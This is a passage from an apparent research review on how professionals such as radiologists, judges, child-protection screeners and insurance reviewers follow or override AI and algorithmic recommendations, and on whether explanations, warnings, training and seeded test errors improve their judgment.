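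Experiments with the public also suggest that labelling advice as AI or human has little effect on whether people take it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed people X-rays with advice about fractures that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. In the first experiment, participants took about 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled as AI but agreed with it just as often. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that in a 2022 experiment, which put human and AI labels on identical advice, people revised their answers to a similar extent under either label. Neither result is much evidence about specialists who have seen hundreds of a particular system's false alarms.

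On this evidence, programmes should tell arbiters which flags came from the AI, because the source helps them judge what a flag means. The system in the London study, for example, did not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, so an arbiter who knew this had good reason to check the earlier images. The problem in Sweden may have been that the panel knew the source of a flag but not how often recalls based on that source found cancer. If its members had seen that 22% of their AI-only recalls found cancer, compared with 3.4% of their single-radiologist recalls, knowing that a flag came from the AI might have made them more willing to recall the patient.

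### What the AI should show them

The London arbiters saw the AI's boxes but no scores, so a borderline flag looked the same as a near-certain one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence in each mark and the kind of abnormality it has found. But a raw score could mislead a panel because it doesn't reflect the radiologists' decisions to clear the mammogram. In the Norwegian data, about one in ten of the highest-scoring mammograms showed cancer. In the three programmes that sent AI-only flags to a panel, about one in a hundred of those flags led to a recall that found cancer. A more useful display would show the local cancer rate among women with a similar score whom both radiologists had cleared.

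Earlier mammograms are the hardest evidence to use well. When Martiniussen and colleagues could compare false alarms with earlier images, they rated 93% as normal. They rated 58% of a similar set as normal when they had no earlier images. Both figures are probably higher than a clinic would see, because the reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer. In Aberdeen, 54% of dismissals were made because nothing notable had changed since the last mammogram. But a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. In the London study, 75% of the women whose correct AI warnings were overruled had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The lack of change may have wrongly reassured the arbiters. If an AI had compared the images itself, the panel would know that it had flagged the spot despite the lack of change.

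Fewer false marks would also help. A stricter threshold in Aberdeen would have cut the flags from 1,345 to 896 and still flagged ten of the 11 extra cancers. In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the top-scoring cases that the software had flagged only for calcifications with a regional score below 75. A programme could try not flagging such cases and check whether the pattern holds.

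Arbiters also need to learn which warnings they were wrong to dismiss. They hear the result of every recall within weeks, but a cancer they missed may be diagnosed two years later at another hospital. A screening programme could match dismissed AI warnings against new diagnoses once a year and show the arbiters the original images, including those where the AI's box was in the wrong place.

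## Override in courts, welfare offices, hiring and insurance

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released, whereas a screening programme can learn years later which of its dismissed AI warnings were cancers. Welfare offices, employers and insurers have versions of the same problem. Their staff also often have wider discretion than a radiologist, and discretion makes a mistaken override harder to define. A judge, for example, may reject an accurate risk score because the defendant is only 19.

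The software in most court studies is also much simpler than the AI in hospitals. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. A typical tool adds up points for age, past convictions and missed court dates. Such tools are only moderately accurate. One analysis of six pretrial tools found that, between 64% and 73% of the time, they would score a defendant who gets into trouble before trial higher than one who does not. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

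### The outcomes nobody observes

Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, require money before release, or keep the defendant in jail. Researchers can count missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants, but not among those in jail. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

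Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them get into trouble. A risk score would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 12 of whom got into trouble. The comparison then depends on the other ten, whom the judge jailed. The score does better than the judge if three of them would have got into trouble, for a total of 15, and worse if five would have, for a total of 17. Released defendants with similar scores may be a poor guide to how those ten would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that is missing from the data.

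*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what jailed defendants would have done if released, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges there release nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. Stricter judges see a similar mix of people, so those outcomes can be used to estimate how the defendants they jailed would have behaved. Without these estimates, the data were compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

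### How often judges override, and for whom

The mid-Atlantic study covers 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, in a city that had developed its own risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 hearings from a randomised trial that began in 2017 in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score and a recommendation only when the case number was even. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool estimates whether people will return to court.

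| Place | Recommendation | Judges departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Dane County | Release on a promise | 11% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 48% |
| New York, misdemeanours | Release on a promise | 17% |
| New York, nonviolent felonies | Release on a promise | 49% |
| New York, violent felonies | Release on a promise | 70% |

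In the first two places, judges rejected harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. Judges may not have intended some of the 12% in the first row, because the study counts defendants who could not pay bail as detained.

The Dane County trial also shows that agreement with a recommendation is a poor measure of reliance on it. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge had not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the score 70% of the time, but that is the figure for cases in which the score was hidden.

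When the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, New York's judges followed it for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants, although it had recommended release at almost the same rate for all three groups. The Data Collaborative linked the gap to the extra weight judges put on criminal records and unstable housing. The tool had already counted both, so a judge who added them again would overstate the risk. The figures don't cover what happened after release, so we can't tell from them which overrides were mistakes.

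*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the scores from a sentencing tool that they called "useless" and "boring". The paper describes interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in the state.

### Whether the overrides helped

A judge may depart from a risk score because they disagree about who is risky or about how much risk to accept. Angelova and colleagues isolated disagreement about who is risky by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

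The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so experience didn't seem to help them as it had helped radiologists resist wrong advice. They overrode the score about as often as the others did, and for apparently similar defendants, but seemed to make better use of information the score lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. One-sided feedback may explain why experience didn't help, since judges hear about people who offend on release but never learn which of the people they jailed would have caused no trouble.

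A court could not simply reserve discretion for the best tenth of judges, because the estimates were good enough to describe judges as a group but too imprecise to identify reliably which ones were in that tenth.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did worse than the judge. The trial was randomised, so they could compare decisions made with and without the score. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each contain the same unknown number of people who would behave well if released on a promise. If the judge releases 560 of these people in one group and 540 in the other, 20 fewer people in the first group had to post bail needlessly, whatever that number is. Researchers can directly count the people who were released and got into trouble.

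By this measure, showing the judge the score did not make decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. A language model tested in place of the judge also did worse, but that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their comparison did not penalize an algorithm for being too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the strict threshold. A score can rank people better than most judges and still come with a poor rule for whom to detain. The Dane County data also come largely from one judge, who may have been unusually good.

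The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), suggests that following or overriding the score may have mattered little there. The score changed judges' decisions modestly. Among defendants with a high risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% were released on a promise when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But involvement in new criminal activity was similar among all defendants, at 28% in the group with the score and 27% in the group without it. The researchers estimated that the bail decision changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even perfect overrides could have prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

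### When judges have other aims

In Virginia, judges' overrides weakened a risk score's effect on crime. The state introduced the score in 2002 to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent felony offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for this leniency avoided a jail or prison sentence or got a reduced one. Even so, offenders just inside the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, so the score had some influence.

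Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high risk scores. Judges often treated them leniently anyway, because courts have long considered the young less blameworthy. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones, but full compliance would have raised it by 15. The 2024 version of the study reports no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Simulations suggest that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall while increasing sentences for the young. Records of reoffending cannot settle whether the judges were wrong, because that depends on how a court should weigh these results.

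Judges also used the same discretion in ways that are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Judges also have to consider how a decision will look if it goes wrong. Kentucky's judges could already see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk when a law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased decisions not to require it by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. These decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything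 new about them from the score.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Elections seem to have a similar influence, but toward detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior then returned to normal, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

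Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court evidence does not suggest over-reliance. That seems right if over-reliance means using the score instead of thinking, since judges reject so many recommendations. But the Kentucky result shows that people can follow advice without believing it is more accurate than their own judgment, and override rates alone would not reveal this.

### Child-protection scores, right and wrong

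Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which families to investigate with help from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed it wrong data, often by recording a family's history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed this natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by calculating what the scores should have been.

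The screeners were good at avoiding omission errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They investigated families who should have had the highest-risk label about equally often, however low the displayed score was.

Screeners were less successful at avoiding commission errors. The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Screeners sent 66% of all reports with this label for investigation, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. They showed some ability to spot false labels, but most false labels still led to an investigation. Some of those families might have been investigated without the label, since the overall investigation rate was about 45%.

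The screeners were better placed to catch errors than a radiologist looking at a doubtful mark, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family records that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so the result may not apply to people trained with it. A "wrong" score here means one based on faulty data, which is easier to detect than a bad prediction from correct data.

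Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a working tool helps. In a randomised trial with 4,681 reports, teams of about five social workers decided whom to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score, based on a form of logistic regression, that predicted removal to foster care within two years. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills report that children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

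Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Using injuries as the outcome, together with random assignment, therefore avoids the selective labels problem in the court studies.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall, or more high-scoring families. Someone measuring the tool by how often staff followed it might have concluded that it did nothing. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had recently changed. Simulations indicated that teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have, though the trial could not test that directly. The tool also seemed to reduce investigations of Black children with low scores, but only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

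A second trial found a benefit from using the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, more of the highest-risk children were placed in foster care or given services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital admissions because they depend on someone noticing the maltreatment and calling. Still, the two trials are the best evidence outside medicine that people with discretion can use a score well.

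### Hiring and advice that fits a stereotype

Hiring has selective labels too, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers can still compare different managers' hires. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees.

Recruiters may also make the opposite mistake and accept a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested this in an experiment with 528 people who screened applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers simulated an AI model's recommendations to control their racial bias. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the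 time.

The researchers had matched the main candidates' qualifications, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. The finding does not mean that people would accept a biased recommendation for an obviously unqualified applicant. But real recruiters often choose among applicants with similar qualifications, where each decision looks reasonable by itself and the bias appears only when someone compares many decisions.

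People might also follow advice more readily when it matches a prejudice, which is called *selective adherence*. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for this in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The paper suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, but the experiment cannot rule out a lasting difference between officials and the public.

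Selective adherence would produce racial gaps like those in New York and Virginia, but so could case details missing from the data. The Dutch researchers, by contrast, controlled what participants saw.

### What is known about insurance denials

Insurance reviewers decide whether to pay for care that a doctor has recommended. Much of the public evidence on how they use algorithms comes from lawsuits and leaked documents, so allegations need to be separated from the findings of courts and inquiries.

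The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a UnitedHealth subsidiary's program for estimating how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged that the insurer used these estimates to end payment against doctors' advice, and that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

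The 90% figure, if correct, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the tool's error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal ten, and nine of those are reversed. The total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from nine to 999, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many people with good cases may be too ill to do so.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used company records to show that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review process during that period, but the rates do not show how many of the denied requests a reviewer would have approved without the software.

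### Written reasons, approvals and targets

An organisation can make it easier or harder for its staff to override a recommendation. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Before the recommendation was introduced, only 32% of defendants avoided money bail. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases then rose by about half, so judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the recommendation was against it.

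Virginia's judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and about 80% of sentences fall within them. But the risk tool only added an alternative to the sentences the guidelines already allowed, so a judge could still send a low-risk offender to prison within the usual range without explaining why. That may be one reason so many judges did.

Allegheny County had a stricter rule, requiring a supervisor's approval, yet screeners still closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. The county later set its software to preselect an investigation for certain high-risk reports and no investigation for certain low-risk ones. Supervisors regularly change both defaults, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department. The low-risk default deserves closer watching,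 because if the agency wrongly closes a report, nobody visits the family to discover the mistake.

Work targets can limit discretion more than any requirement to give reasons for an override. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023, from internal documents, that managers wanted UnitedHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length estimated by the nH Predict algorithm. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, a reviewer could allow one patient more time only by giving others less. Staff would be allowed to override the estimate but could rarely do so and still meet the target.

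Targets for speed can also improve work when they leave the decision open. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing managers' assignments with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Suggesting a completion date raised it by about four percentage points. The experiment measured only punctuality, so it doesn't show whether the analysts' decisions got better or worse.

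None of these studies isolated the effect of requiring a written reason for overrides. A court could do so with little effort by copying Dane County's method and requiring reasons only in even-numbered cases. If judges overrode less often in those cases but their overrides were no more accurate, the rule would have discouraged overrides without improving them.

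## Can training, explanations or warnings improve override?

Training, explanations and warnings might change how willing people are to disagree with the AI without making them better at choosing when to disagree. The same is true of a rule that makes judges explain each override. A good remedy leads people to reject more of the AI's wrong output without rejecting more of its correct output.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff reject 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. After a stern warning, they reject 60 wrong ones and 135 right ones, so they catch 20 more errors but discard 90 more correct recommendations. A better remedy would also get them to reject 60 wrong ones, but still only 45 right ones. The two remedies would look equally effective in a study that tested people only on wrong recommendations.

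### Explanations that highlight an image

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps clinicians notice when those reasons are bad. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard research model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

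| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw explanations (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

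The biased model's explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Many may not have known what the odd highlights meant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Radiologists might have done better, because reading X-rays is their job.

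*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports another experiment, in which specialists gained little from heatmaps. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps made with the SmoothGrad method raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

One likely reason is that a heatmap saves little work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but a clinician still has to examine that part to tell whether the disease is there.

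### Explanations in words

A language model can give reasons for its answer, which might make the answer easier for a professional to check but might also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree with suggested diagnoses more often, although a notable share of the explanations contained errors.

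*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's first answer right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
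|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the results varied depending on whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain answer. But they followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer, so the table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

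They did follow right answers somewhat more often, even when the reasoning was faulty. Asking GPT-4 for reasoning had also made it right on one more case in 20. In cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit, though an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured it. So the reasoning may help people accept good advice, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps them reject bad advice.

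The ranked list did worse on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can make a list seem complete, so physicians stop considering others. But GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format, so part of the difference may come from the cases.

Citations give a professional something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which used Meta's Llama-4 Scout to answer dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the answer before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their judgments of the citations made a large difference to how they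 handled disagreement:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting answers with good citations was a sensible policy overall. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of the physicians found a supporting citation and 65.8% otherwise. The policy failed when a cited passage covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

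The table does not prove that citations caused the mistakes. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged its sources generously. The researchers did not vary the citations, and the most worrying figure comes from only 23 decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources may help most when readers can quickly tell whether they settle the question.

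### Warnings and traffic lights

The simplest warning is a notice that AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people got advice from a language model while solving logic problems and estimating quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the right answers. This is unsurprising for the disclaimer, which is the same on every answer and so doesn't show which ones are wrong.

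A warning can be more effective if it appears mainly on bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning with 72 physicians who had all received AI training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

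The trial's registered plan, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the researchers computed the light:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

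If the benchmark were 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 85 and 75 would average 85 and produce a red light. Ratings of 100, 95 and 90 would average 95 and produce an orange one.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scoring plan on Syfrah (2026), a clinical trial tracking site, gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and one for each plausible alternative, so avoiding a single wrong diagnosis could raise a physician's score considerably.

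The result is promising, but it averages cases with correct and incorrect advice, so physicians could have done worse when the advice was correct. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

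The light works only if the models give wrong answers low ratings. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice and was also one of the three models rating it. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating answers it might not have given. It would be more likely to approve mistakes it made itself, and the other two models may make some of the same ones because companies train their models on similar text.

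Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, and physicians would reject 50 of them without a light. With the light, they reject 90% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 20% of those marked orange or green. If the light marks 80 of the 100 red, physicians reject 72 of those and four of the others, or 76 in all. If it marks only 40 red, they reject 36 and 12, or 48 in all, which is slightly worse than having no light. Even in the better case, physicians are more likely to accept the 20 errors that the models share than they would be without the light, because it reassures them. A hospital would need to test the light on the model's real mistakes and count how often it turns red on good advice.

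### Withholding doubtful advice

Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention a different approach, in which the software withholds the recommendations most likely to mislead. It comes from a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. They read every scan with and without a deep-learning system based on ResNet50 and Siamese networks, leaving at least two weeks between the two readings.

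The system raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers had warned them about low-confidence answers, and the screen showed the system's confidence in colour. But when that confidence was lowest, the clinicians did worse with the system than without it. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the system had misled them.

The system scored each scan from 0 for a healthy ligament to 1 for a tear. The researchers estimated that scores between about 0.10 and 0.88 were more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They proposed hiding the system's answer in that range, which would have affected 16 of the 200 scans.

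| In 8,000 readings | Answer always shown | Answer hidden on 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Right judgments overturned | 132 | 77 |
| Total mistakes | 290 | 265 |

The rule would prevent 55 harmful changes but also 27 helpful ones, which is probably a better ratio than a general warning would achieve. These numbers are estimates, because no clinician read scans under the rule. The researchers instead substituted each clinician's unaided answer on the 16 scans. They also chose the range using the same readings they tested it on, which tends to make a rule look better than it will be on new cases.

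A simple calculation shows when hiding an answer makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right on a case and *h* the chance that the clinician would be right alone. If their errors are independent and the clinician is equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice, showing the answer improves accuracy when

p(1 − h) > (1 − p)h

The left side is the chance that the AI could correct the clinician, and the right side is the chance that it could mislead them. The condition simplifies to *p* > *h*. An answer with an 85% chance of being right would therefore help a trainee who is right 75% of the time but harm a specialist who is right 95%. Clinicians who can tell good advice from bad could benefit even when *p* is below *h*.

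*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method called conformal prediction. The software produces a set of possible answers, built to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Limiting the person's choice to this set has improved accuracy on some tasks. But the person cannot choose a right answer that the software left out, and nobody checks the cases the software decides alone.

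### Training and accountability

Physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour AI course but were still swayed by bad advice. The traffic-light trial required physicians to have at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and the cues still improved their scores. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the training may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. Sterz and colleagues call the benefits inconsistent, both for training and for adding confidence scores to a system's output.

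A general course teaches that AI makes mistakes, but professionals may also need to learn what a particular system's mistakes look like. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. Any test of this training should also include plenty of correct advice, because people who have just seen a series of planted errors might start rejecting all of the AI's advice.

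The evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to improve reliance, lists it among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Accountability gives people a reason to check, whether or not they know more about AI. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students used an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no such benefit from telling professional pilots they would be held accountable. Pilots who reported feeling responsible for their performance checked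 the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

These experiments predate current AI. Extra checking was also unusually effective in the students' task because reliable gauges were on the same screen as the aid, whereas a radiologist who looks longer at a faint shadow may still be unsure. Still, the experiments suggest that organisations should hold people accountable for accuracy. If a hospital asks doctors to justify every disagreement with the AI but never asks why they agreed with it, it gives them a reason to agree.

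### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

An organisation can measure how well its staff catch AI errors by *seeding* some. It attaches wrong AI output to old cases with known answers and mixes them into the ordinary workload. Staff should know about the practice but not which cases are seeded, and the software has to intercept each seeded case before it can affect a patient. Seeding shows how often staff go along with wrong advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call this rate "erroneous advice concordance" and suggest that hospitals monitor it.

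Suppose a hospital seeds 50 errors among 5,000 cases and a reviewer catches 40, a catch rate of 80%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. If *k* is the number caught and *n* the number seeded, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For a reviewer who caught 40 of 50 seeded errors, the interval is (41.92 ± 5.87) / 53.84, or about 67% to 89%. If the AI makes 100 real errors in a month and they are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, this reviewer would miss between 11 and 33. A colleague who caught only 33 of 50 might be just as good, because chance could explain the difference. Seeding 200 errors would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the reviewer caught 160 of them, it would run from 74% to 85%.

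The hospital should also include cases with known answers on which the AI is right, because testing on seeded errors alone can make the worse reviewer look better. Suppose a second reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors but rejects 90 of 450 right answers, while the first rejects nine. In 1,000 ordinary cases with an AI that is 98% accurate, the second reviewer would catch 18 of 20 errors and the first would catch 16. But the second would also reject 196 right answers, compared with about 20 for the first.

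Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. The AI's own past mistakes, confirmed by later tests, are probably a better source than invented ones. Seeding too many would make errors common enough to change how people work. The same test can evaluate a remedy, for instance by showing a traffic light on a random half of the cases and comparing how often staff reject the AI's right and wrong answers with and without it.

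### Watching the AI across many cases

Some failures are almost invisible to a person handling one case at a time. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a doctor who sees 20 of its answers can expect two errors instead of one. But even at the 5% rate, about a quarter of such batches would contain two or more errors. A hospital that checks 400 answers against later test results would find about 40 errors instead of 20, and chance alone would almost never produce that increase.

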